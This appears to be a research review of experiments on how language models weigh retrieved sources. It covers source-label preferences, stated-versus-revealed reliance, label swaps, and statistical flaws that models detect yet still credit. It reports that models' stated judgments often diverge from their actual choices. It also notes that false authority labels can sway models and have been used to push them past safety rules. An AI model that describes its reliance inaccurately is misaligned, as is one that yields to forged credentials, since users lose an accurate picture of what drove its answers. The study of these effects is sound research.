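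The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of the control questions, even though the inputs were identical. If removing a document had changed 4% of the answers, that would have shown almost nothing about the document's effect. Experimenters therefore need to rerun the unedited prompt as a baseline and collect several answers in each condition. Pradhan and Goley collected 20 per condition, with new names for the people and organisations each time.

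Zhou and colleagues generate four answers without the document. If the model's original answer agreed with the document, they count the document as influential when at most one of the four also agrees, and as non-influential when at least three do. They leave out cases where exactly two agree. With only four answers, a document that raises the chance of an answer from 50% to near certainty would be labeled influential in 5 cases out of 16, labeled non-influential in another 5, and left out in 6. Most real cases are probably clearer than this, since annotators who reviewed 100 errors in a model's reports of its influences questioned only 8 of the influence labels.

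### Documents that confirm what the model already knew

Suppose the model answers 74 °C with probability 0.90 from memory and 0.99 with the government page. The user sees the same answer either way, so it is unclear whether the increase means the model relied on the page.

Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, the document did not move the answer, and they state that the rule measures "dependence, not internal reliance". A model's agreement with a source is independent support for an answer if the model would have given that answer anyway, but it adds no evidence if the model gave the answer only because of the source. Someone who wants to know how many independent reasons there are to believe the figure needs this distinction.

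The page still had an effect, but its apparent size depends on the scale. The probability rose by only 0.09, while the odds rose elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1. The extra confidence might lead the model to leave out a warning, stop searching sooner, or keep to 74 °C when another page gives 47 °C. An experimenter could test the last possibility by adding the contrary page to the input, once with the government page and once without it.

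Memory and the page are each enough to produce the answer, so removing the page changes nothing, and experimenters have no simple way to remove the memory for comparison. But a score of zero doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Two copies of a report about last week's election could each score zero, because removing one leaves the other, even if the model's weights contain nothing about the election. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that would wrongly attribute this answer to the weights, because it attributes everything to them if no document has a positive leave-one-out score.

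Altering the page's claim is more informative here than removing the page, which can only show that the model would have given the same answer without it, not that the model didn't use it. Someone who remembers that a train leaves at 9:10 might still check the timetable. Without the timetable they would have left home at the same time, but if it had shown 9:00 they would have left earlier, so most people would agree that they relied on it. Similarly, if the page is changed from 74 °C to 47 °C and the model answers 47 °C, then its original, correct answer depended on the page being correct, even though it could have produced that answer alone. If it still answers 74 °C and points out the probable misprint, its memory determined the answer.

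## Named sources and credentials: what models say and which source wins

Relabelling experiments can also check stated reliance by asking the same model which source is more credible and comparing its reply with the source that wins. Schuster and colleagues did this with invented sources and facts. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used real news outlets, journals and shops. In both studies, a "preference" means only a consistent tendency in a model's choices.

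### Who wins a conflict between invented sources

The first study tested 13 models from four families with downloadable weights (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3). Each model saw 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables in both orders. The tables were labeled with invented names of government agencies, newspapers, private people or social media users. The models could tell which type of source a name belonged to at least 98% of the time.

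All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Private people and social media users tied in the combined ranking. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and no model had circular preferences.

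Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.74. It stayed between 0.71 and 0.83 when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction, changed the answer symbols, or stopped mentioning sources in the instruction, which reduces the concern that the value could be fragile with only four source types to rank.

Models can rank sources in the same order but differ greatly in how strongly they prefer one over another. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, a government label gave a table an advantage of 29.6 percentage points over a table with no source, but only 3.4 over one attributed to a social media user. For that model, having a source mattered far more than which source it was.

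Popularity had a clear effect on all the models, which tended to favour newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. Most models only slightly preferred people with academic titles, older people, women, and newspapers based in the same place as the subject of the question. In the human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite, people find men more credible, so the models didn't simply reproduce that prejudice. The small effect of titles seems reasonable, since being a professor is weak evidence that someone knows a stranger's date of birth.

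These results came from forced choices. With two equally plausible values and no way to check either, "Can't be answered" is arguably the best reply, so the study also tested a version that offered it. Seven of the 13 models gave this option less than 4% probability. The other six, mostly larger models, gave it between 9% and 59%. Source labels had no consistent effect on abstention. For example, they lowered its probability from 59% to 46% in Qwen2.5-32B but raised it from 46% to 56% in Qwen2.5-14B. Even with this option, 11 of the 13 models ranked the four source types in the same order as before, so forcing an answer doesn't explain that order.

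### Asking the same models who is credible

To measure the models' stated preferences, Schuster and colleagues removed the tables and asked only about the sources, with questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" They tested 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper and old against young, on the 13 models, for a total of 195 cases. For each contrast, they used 20 wordings and 1,000 pairs of names, again in both orders.

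In 139 cases (71%), the preference the model stated when asked directly was in the same direction as its behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38 (19%), the model's answer and its behaviour showed significant preferences in opposite directions. The remaining 18 fit neither description.

The reversals mostly involved models that had behaved unusually. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only two to favour young people over old in the conflicts, and both favoured the old when asked directly. Agreement between models therefore rose from a W of 0.59 in behaviour to 0.77 in the direct questions. Models give the conventional answer more often than they act on it, so a survey of their stated preferences would overstate how similarly they behave. Some of the 38 reversals probably matter little, because each behavioural estimate uses nearly 15,000 prompts, and with that many even a tiny preference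 about age or gender can be statistically significant.

The difference in strength is harder to interpret because some of it comes from the format. A direct question contains almost nothing except the two names, whereas in a conflict both the label and the order of the tables affect the answer, and order has a large effect in many of these models.

It is also unclear whether the stated judgment is the mistaken one. If a registry is even slightly more reliable than a stranger and there is no other evidence, someone who has to choose between their dates should pick the registry's every time. A model that names the registry in answer to 95% of direct questions but follows it in 60% of conflicts may be applying a sound judgment too rarely rather than overstating a weak one.

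### Real outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4. In the direct test, a model ranked two sources by journalistic standards, the quality of their published papers, or their reliability as a shop. In the indirect test, the model acted as an editor, a lecturer or a buyer and chose between two items with different source labels. The news stories were machine-written on the same topic and the papers were paraphrases of one abstract, so within each pair only the wording and label differed. The products differed only in label. The researchers compared every pair of sources equally often and scored each source by the share of its comparisons it won.

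Agreement between the stated and revealed rankings varied widely across models and kinds of source. For some credentials, the stated and revealed preferences were opposites. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to rate news accounts on X more highly if they had fewer followers, but when it chose between articles, it favoured accounts with more followers.

The direct questions nearly always produced the stronger preferences. The table shows the standard deviation of the sources' scores, which is 0 when every source wins equally often and would be about 29 if a model always applied one fixed ranking.

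| Model | News outlets: asked / choosing | Journals: asked / choosing | Shops: asked / choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 / 18.1 | 29.5 / 13.7 | 27.9 / 18.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 / 16.9 | 23.5 / 6.4 | 28.8 / 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 / 10.7 | 4.0 / 5.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 |

When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini ranked outlets and journals almost without exception. Ministral did the same for shops, but the shop's name made almost no difference to which product it chose. The spread in scores between sources was larger for direct questions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and source set, and three of the five exceptions came from Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. A spread near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model read the label and ignored it, since a model that always chose the first product would also give every shop a score of 50%.

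In both studies, a model's stated judgment of a source reveals little about how strongly that source will influence its choice. Stated judgments predict the direction of that influence fairly well in the first study and less well in the second. Khan and colleagues conclude that finding out a model's preferences in use requires testing it under conditions close to that use.

Context explains part of the mismatch. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% of comparisons about electronics and 51% of those about groceries. A single general rating of the journal or the shop couldn't predict both results, so the stated ranking is incomplete here rather than false. However, the models didn't always prefer the more relevant source. For papers in computational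 linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a leading conference on machine translation.

The form of a source's name also affects how often a model prefers it. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of that account. The outlet's ordinary web address didn't cause this drop. The model apparently failed to connect the handle with the organisation, so a high stated rating of the Associated Press would not have helped a post from its own account. Khan and colleagues also point out the opposite danger, that an impostor could choose a handle resembling a trusted name.

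The models also handled credentials inconsistently, often treating "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of "years old". However, they favoured higher values of the h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, in both versions of the test.

### Swapping the labels on real news

Invented or paraphrased stories remove differences in content, while real articles show how source labels affect a model's choice when the content also differs. Khan and colleagues used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups reports of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They had each model choose the article that best met journalistic standards, first with the outlets' names hidden and then with them shown. Showing the names moved most of the larger models further towards left-leaning and centrist outlets.

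The researchers then swapped the outlet names on the articles. Articles from right-leaning outlets did better under the names of left-leaning or centrist ones. The text hadn't changed, so the names must have caused the difference. The smaller models reacted much less, in line with their weaker preferences elsewhere. The researchers also looked for an explanation in ten collections of training text by counting documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News, for example, appeared often but ranked low.

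Choosing an article is still some way from answering a question with citations. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, came closer to ordinary RAG. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and counted which article the answer cited. Their index is:

Citation Preference Index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

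The index ranged from 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o at 9.2%. An index of 10% means 55 citations of left-leaning articles for every 45 of right-leaning ones, so every model tilted modestly to the left. Six conventional search methods, given the same articles, scored between −2.8% and 1.6%.

Removing the outlets' names substantially reduced the tilt, and swapping the names nearly reversed it. If the models were responding to political leaning, they had little besides the names to infer it from. GPT-4o identified an article's leaning 64% of the time from the text alone, when guessing would give 50%, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

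Dai and colleagues advise against stripping source names from retrieved documents, because the names also help a model distinguish established journalism from unverified sites. Removing them might make a model's citations more politically balanced but less reliable overall.

### Human and machine authors

Even a label that carries no reputation can affect citations. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) told three models whether a human or a language model had written each retrieved document. This information changed citation precision (the share of cited documents that were relevant) or recall (the share of relevant documents that the answer cited) by 3 to 18 percentage points.

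The fuller results appear as a chapter of a doctoral thesis by Abolghasemi (2026), *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*. The models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4, answered 500 questions from each of two datasets. Each question came with ten documents, only one of which contained the answer. In the clearest comparison, all the documents were human-written and only the labels varied:

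| Model | Citation precision: answer document labelled human, others machine | Citation precision: labels reversed | Correct answers: the same two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 52.3% | 44.8% | 78.0% / 77.2% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 45.7% | 80.8% / 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 65.8% | 78.4% / 79.4% |

All three models cited more accurately when the human label was on the right document. Their instructions were to cite only relevant documents that contained the answer, and the labels gave no information about which documents those were, so "bias" is a fair term for this effect. It also appeared when ordinary first and last names replaced the word "human", though it was usually smaller.

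The answers barely changed. For Llama 3, precision moved by almost 12 points and correctness by about 2. Authorship labels seem to have influenced which document these models credited more than what they answered. That matters for stated reliance because readers see the citation.

Not all models prefer human sources, however. When Schuster and colleagues set "User" against "AI Assistant" as conflicting sources, smaller models tended to favour the assistant, while larger models and the whole Gemma family favoured the user.

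### Do these preferences survive in 2026 models?

A serious objection to the experiments so far is that a stronger model might give the label less weight if it compared the documents before choosing. The experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small, and allowed little or no reasoning before the choice. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter, and Khan and colleagues required models to give the choice before the explanation.

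*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. It studied 12 models as search agents, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. For each request, an agent wrote a query, received up to ten real web results, reasoned about them and then selected items or searched again.

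Different websites offer different items, so a higher selection rate doesn't by itself show a preference. Song and colleagues hid each result's source, had another model judge which of the user's requirements the result met, and compared only results that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models still preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Ten preferred Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia. Among the four most common sites in each domain, the typical preferred site had an advantage of 15 percentage points over an average site, and the typical avoided site had a disadvantage of 18.

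They then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents picked the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites the other way round, they did so 2% of the time, and when both sites were neutral, 19%. (These are medians across models and domains.)

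The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name. Hotels on Booking.com might have better descriptions, or suit the request in ways the list of requirements missed. When Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and site names, the preferences weakened by about 6 points in each direction but didn't disappear, which suggests that a good part of them came from the items themselves.

Still, the label alone affects which item the agents choose. In a separate test, the agents chose between two matched items, once with their real sources and once with the sources swapped. Carrying the preferred site's label raised the rate at which GPT-5.6-Luna chose an item by 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. The effect was positive for every model in every domain, ranging from 2.5 points for Llama-4-Scout on hotels to 64.7 for Llama-4-Maverick on products.

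Source preference persists in newer models and when models reason before choosing. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences. This fits the earlier finding that larger models distinguish more sharply between sources, perhaps because they have learned more about them. Most of the 12 models are cheaper or open ones, so the strongest systems could differ.

The objection applies more strongly to the comparison with stated judgments. Song and colleagues never asked the agents to rate the websites, so their results don't show whether current models would describe their own preferences accurately. The closest evidence is Guan's experiment with river forecasters, where one model almost always chose the better forecaster but gave that person's claims about natural causes little extra weight. Reversals may or may not be as common in the latest models as the 38 in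 195.

### Why one instruction fails and another works

Two studies tried to reduce models' reliance on source names through prompting, with little success. Khan and colleagues used the AllSides articles and told the model to set aside preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the article. This had little effect, and sometimes the preference for left-leaning and centrist sources grew. Dai and colleagues tried two prompts, one asking for unbiased citations and the other telling the model to analyse each document's political bias first. The political tilt in citations increased in nearly all cases.

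Yet instructions can change a model's choices a good deal. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. When told to focus on delivery speed, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9% by default.

Khan and colleagues see no contradiction, since one prompt tries to suppress a preference and the other steers towards a goal. That seems right, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. Every listing showed a price the model could compare, whereas it had to judge "the quality of the article" for itself. Most Amazon sellers are also unknown, so the model had no learned reputation to weigh against the price instruction.

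Song and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they tested several remedies on the same choices between two matched products. They had noticed agents justifying a preferred shop by saying it is usually cheap when the listing showed no price. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product with and without each remedy.

| Model | No remedy | Told that the site has no relation to price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap | Same price added to both listings |
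|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 59.3% |

Telling the model that an assumption was baseless had almost no effect. Replacing the assumption with its opposite or supplying the missing fact weakened the preference in every model, but the preferred shop still won more than half the time in all of these conditions. Telling the model to disregard an assumption may fail because it leaves the model with no other basis for choosing. Replacing the assumption isn't a full solution, because the new assumption may be untrue and the developer has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

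None of this explains why asking for neutrality sometimes makes the tilt worse. One possibility, which no experiment here tests, is that a model asked for unbiased citations picks the outlets it already rates as unbiased, which are the ones it favored before being asked.

Some prompts may reduce source bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that measures the bias and automatically searches for prompt wording that reduces it, and reports that this was effective. The generic wording that most people would try first has a poor record.

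### Is preferring institutions a bias or good sense?

A civil registry is a better source for someone's date of birth than an anonymous account, and a model that ignored the difference would be worse. Schuster and colleagues say that trust in institutions is generally good, but they don't recommend their ranking as an ideal. Interest groups can capture an institution, and people on the margins of a society are sometimes more credible about their own situation than its official bodies. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans, with good reason, trusted an individual, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, over a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*, on atomic submarines.

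Their experiment can't show whether the models' preferences are justified, because neither of the two invented dates is true. Testing that requires varying a source's reliability and checking whether the model's trust changes with it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) told models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly, and they followed the source more often as that percentage rose. They also followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than the user's belief, which seems reasonable if the source is as credible as it appears.

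*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that when written summaries, figures and outside forecasts pointed to different conclusions, models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than they used explicit information about reliability. Recency is often a sensible guide, but a new report from a source with a bad record can easily be worse than an old one from a good source.

A preference for certain sources can also start as a reasonable inference. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products from invented shops, always rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request. In one version, one shop's label was on the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time even when both products were equally good. When the label was on the better product only half the time, they showed no preference.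 Favouring the shop with the better record does no harm if two products are otherwise equal. It becomes harmful when the record outweighs evidence the model has been given, as seems to happen when an agent picks a hotel that fails a requirement over one that meets it.

By that standard, many of the preferences these studies found are defensible. A reader can't check a birth date from the text of a table, so the source is the best evidence available, and an outlet's reputation gives some evidence of its fact-checking that a single article doesn't. A preference for human-labelled documents is much harder to defend when the task is to find the document that contains the answer. A preference for high follower counts falls somewhere in between, since they measure reach and are at best weak evidence of accuracy.

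Even a justified preference for a source depends on the label being genuine. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) notes that authority cues are already among the techniques people use to get models to break their safety rules. In the label-swapping experiments, the models' choices followed false names placed on real articles and products. Someone who wants a model to favor a claim over a conflicting one may therefore find it easier to attach a respected name to the claim than to improve the evidence for it.

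## Flaws a model can detect but does not discount

A source's name matters most when nobody can check the claim itself. When the text contains a visible flaw, a model that can spot it should give the claim less weight. Testing whether it does requires measuring both detection and discounting. Detection is how often the model names the flaw when asked to review the claim. Discounting is how much less the flawed claim changes the model's answer than a sound version would.

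If a model usually detects a flaw in the evidence but discounts that evidence only a little, its stated and revealed reliance differ. If it also rarely detects the flaw, it lacks the ability to do so, and reminding it to look for flaws won't help. Pradhan and Goley measured detection and discounting in the workplace chats described earlier, where an analyst disagrees with other sources.

### One message in six versions

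They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4. Besides the investment firm's question about customer retention, there were two other scenarios, in which a marketing team estimates the revenue from each dollar of advertising and a county health department estimates how many residents have an infection. The analyst's message comes in six versions, which for a retention estimate of 75% are:

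| Version | What the analyst adds to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Only a mention of a "churn model" |
| Method | 18 months of sales records on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for testing several customer segments |
| Method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and p = 0.0000001 |
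| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from an unrelated kind of analysis |
| Unsuitable method, fit statistic | The same terms, with R² = 0.89 |

A short calculation shows what is wrong with the fourth version. If 75% of a random sample of 2,400 accounts stayed, the standard error of that percentage is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would need about 8 million accounts. With 2,400 accounts, each one changes the retention rate by 0.04 points, so the analyst's interval is only about one and a half accounts wide.

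### Near-perfect detection, little overall discounting

To measure detection, Pradhan and Goley showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to look for problems as a statistical reviewer. All six models objected to every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only replies that named the specific flaw. For the narrow interval, Qwen named the flaw in 95% of replies, OLMo in 97% and the other four in 100%. Opus also calculated the correct interval, 73.3% to 76.7%.

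In the chats, when the analyst stood alone against the other three sources, impossible statistics made the analyst nearly as influential as valid ones did. Describing the method made the analyst much more influential, and adding valid statistics raised that influence further. Adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that further increase, averaged over models and scenarios. For example, if the Source Preference Index were 0.40 with the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics added, it would be about 0.47 with impossible ones.

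The pattern was similar when the models only had to name the source they would rely on most. They chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% for the bare claim.

The unsuitable methods gave the analyst very little extra influence on the estimates. Models also nearly always recognised these methods as flawed in isolation, so in some cases they can act on their judgment of evidence. OLMo was a partial exception, since it named the analyst with the unsuitable method and fit statistic as the most credible source 78% of the time.

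In the retention scenario, Opus questioned the impossible figures in 15.4% of its reasoning traces and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those, or about 10% of all traces. It never raised the problem in about 85% of traces, so its more common failure was not checking at all. Sonnet questioned the figures more often, in 29.4% of traces, and then endorsed the analyst in slightly under half of those.

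In one trace, Qwen wrote that the interval "seems almost too precise" and then adopted the analyst's figure, "assuming it's correct". The rates are less certain, because another model classified the traces. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with only 13 of the 21 that the model had marked as questioning the statistic. If the other eight didn't question it, and endorsed the analyst as most traces did, the 65% is too high.

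Endorsing the analyst after noticing the flaw also may not be a mistake. The interval could be a typing error in an otherwise sound analysis, which might still be better evidence than a partner's guess. Pradhan and Goley accept that a sound method deserves weight, but they hold that impossible statistics should add nothing to that weight, which seems a reasonable minimum standard.

### Unused ability and missing ability

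The average is 74%, but the scenarios differ widely. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources, which would be 25% if the sources had equal weight. This measure is cruder than the index because it combines chats with different levels of agreement, but it gives a figure for each scenario. The shares below are averages over the six models, calculated from the reported results.

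| Scenario | Flaw named in isolation, lowest to highest model | Bare claim | Method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising revenue | 0–23% | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention scenario, where detection was nearly perfect, the models did discount the impossible statistics. Adding these statistics gave Opus and Sonnet no increase over the method alone, and gave GPT-5.4 an increase of one point. By this measure, those three models met the minimum standard, while the other three gave the impossible figures partial credit. When Opus had to name the most credible source, it chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics, 94% with the method alone and 52% with the impossible interval. The study's most memorable example,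 the narrow interval, is weak evidence that models ignore flaws they can detect.

The advertising scenario shows a missing ability. Its flaw is that the analyst reports an impossibly low p-value, 0.00003. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect. The experiment covered 14 regions, and there are 3,432 ways to pick seven of them to receive the adverts. A permutation test compares the actual result with the results under all the other assignments, so its p-value can't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

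Haiku and OLMo never identified this problem in isolation, and GPT-5.4, the best model, did so only 23% of the time. Their failures are understandable, because the message doesn't say that the analyst used a permutation test. An ordinary test based on the interval in the same message (revenue of $3.10 to $5.30 per dollar) would also give a p-value below 0.0001 against breaking even, so if anything, the "valid" p-value of 0.006 looks odd.

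Disease prevalence is the best remaining evidence that models can detect a flaw without discounting for it. The analyst's model combines wastewater samples with clinical data, and the flawed message reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two. Noise in both measurements limits how closely they can agree. Pradhan and Goley put the limit at about 0.75 and the highest published correlation at about 0.87. Five of the six models named this flaw at least 75% of the time in isolation, yet all six gave the analyst more influence when the message reported 0.97 than when it reported the valid 0.71. GPT-5.4 named the flaw only 20% of the time, so its failure to discount the message is mostly another case of being unable to detect the flaw. Recognising the flaw also takes outside knowledge about wastewater data, which a model may not use unless asked to look for problems.

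### The checklist was more selective than its authors report

Pradhan and Goley tried to close the gap with three additions to the system prompt. One was an instruction to evaluate all sources critically, which barely changed how much most models relied on impossible figures. Another was an instruction to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The last was a checklist of the kinds of flaw tested in the experiment, such as precision that doesn't fit the sample size, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. They conclude that even the checklist produced "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment".

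The paper's own figures don't support that conclusion. The table shows the Source Preference Index with and without the checklist, and the gap between valid and impossible statistics.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap without checklist | Gap with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
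| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The checklist widened the gap between reliance on valid and impossible figures in all six models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, with reliance on impossible figures down by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04. Opus and Sonnet also became more selective, but they relied noticeably less on valid figures too. In Qwen and OLMo, the checklist increased reliance on both versions, which made the original problem worse despite the wider gap. The instruction to verify consistency was selective mainly in Opus, where it cut reliance on impossible figures by 0.24 and on valid ones by 0.05.

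Pradhan and Goley are right that none of these prompts is a solution. The checklist names the planted flaws, which a real user wouldn't know in advance, and the reported averages don't show whether it helped in all three scenarios. But the results contradict their claim that combining sources leaves the ability "resistant to reactivation". Tests of such prompts should include sound evidence as well as flawed evidence, because a prompt that reduces reliance on flawed evidence might reduce reliance on sound evidence too.

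### What the probes found inside two models

A model might fail to discount a flaw because nothing in its internal processing distinguishes impossible statistics from valid ones. Pradhan and Goley tested this in Qwen and OLMo with linear probes. Each layer of a model represents the text as long lists of numbers. A probe classifies new prompts using the difference between the average list for prompts with valid statistics and the average for prompts with impossible ones. The researchers trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising the wording. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random impossible example above a random valid one, so 0.5 is chance.

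When the input contained only the analyst's message, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with an average score of 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo. In the four-source chats, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.56. A similar probe that separated suitable from unsuitable methods still scored 0.83 and 0.92 in those chats. Pradhan and Goley infer that models represent whether a text reads like competent analysis, but that combining sources suppresses the information about whether its numbers are valid.

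The 0.87 figure counts a probe as successful even when it is consistently wrong. Probes trained on disease prevalence and tested on the other two scenarios scored 0 in both models, ranking every valid message above every impossible one. Pradhan and Goley converted those scores to 1. Without the conversion, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.46, which show no sign of a single internal signal for invalid numbers. Pradhan and Goley suggest that the direction reverses because the disease flaw is a different kind of violation. A simpler possibility is that the probes respond to the digits, since the impossible retention and advertising messages contain p-values with strings of zeros, while the impossible disease message only has a higher correlation.

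The information also does not always disappear in the chats. Probes fell to chance when transferred between scenarios, but one trained and tested within the retention scenario scored 0.995 in OLMo. That probe may also rely on digits, but the difference between the two versions was still available to the model.

Stronger evidence comes from measuring which parts of Qwen pushed its estimate towards the analyst. They pushed less when the method was unsuitable, but there was no similar drop when the statistics were impossible. This analysis ran with reasoning switched off, but in the four models that Pradhan and Goley tested both ways, switching it on didn't improve how well the estimates separated valid from impossible statistics.

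### Why this is not sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. In these chats, the person who asks for the estimate is a senior figure who has often already given one, such as the partner who guesses 85% retention. The models moved away from that guess, where a sycophantic model would have moved towards it, and followed a lone analyst whose message looked rigorous. Describing the senior figure as a peer changed the analyst's influence by at most 0.013 on the index in any model, while describing the method with valid statistics raised it by 0.445 on average.

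Training to please people doesn't seem to be the main cause either. OLMo's developers released versions from successive stages of training, and the weakness was already present after the first stage tested, in which the model learns from example answers. The gap between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 after that stage and 0.06 after the last, while the gap between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61. Hiding the user's opinion can reduce sycophancy but would not affect this problem.

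### Related tests and newer models

No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the experiment yet. The closest parallel is *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which tested 12 models with downloadable weights. One task was a logic puzzle that required finding a set of true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Such a puzzle is hard to solve, but a proposed solution can be checked by going through the conditions. When asked to judge wrong solutions, and allowed to write out their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of them. When the models had to solve the puzzle with the same solution supplied, all 12 adopted 93–100% of the solutions they had rejected, including Qwen3-32B, which adopted all of them after rejecting every wrong solution.

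Much of this gap may arise because the models don't check the solutions. Ten of the models did no better than chance when asked for a one-word verdict on these solutions, so they could judge them only by working through the conditions. In related science problems, most of the models wrote almost no working before answering, although they had room for it. The exception, Gemma-4-31B, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when it wrote least and 21% when it wrote most. Pradhan and Goley's models were allowed but not required to reason, and that doesn't guarantee that a model will check anything.

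Newer models differ widely in how much they favour a source they recognise as better. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models fictional disputes between a source that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and one that had been right in four. They then swapped the two track records and measured how often each model's choice changed with them. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 identified it every time and shifted by 6 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by 33, and GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice completely. A recent model can therefore both recognise a better source and follow it, though a track record stated in the prompt is easier to use than a flaw the model has to find.

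Instructions helped here too. In two 27B Qwen models, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other. Adding a rule for weighing the evidence raised it to about 65 points in both. Neither instruction helped with a smaller Qwen model, so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

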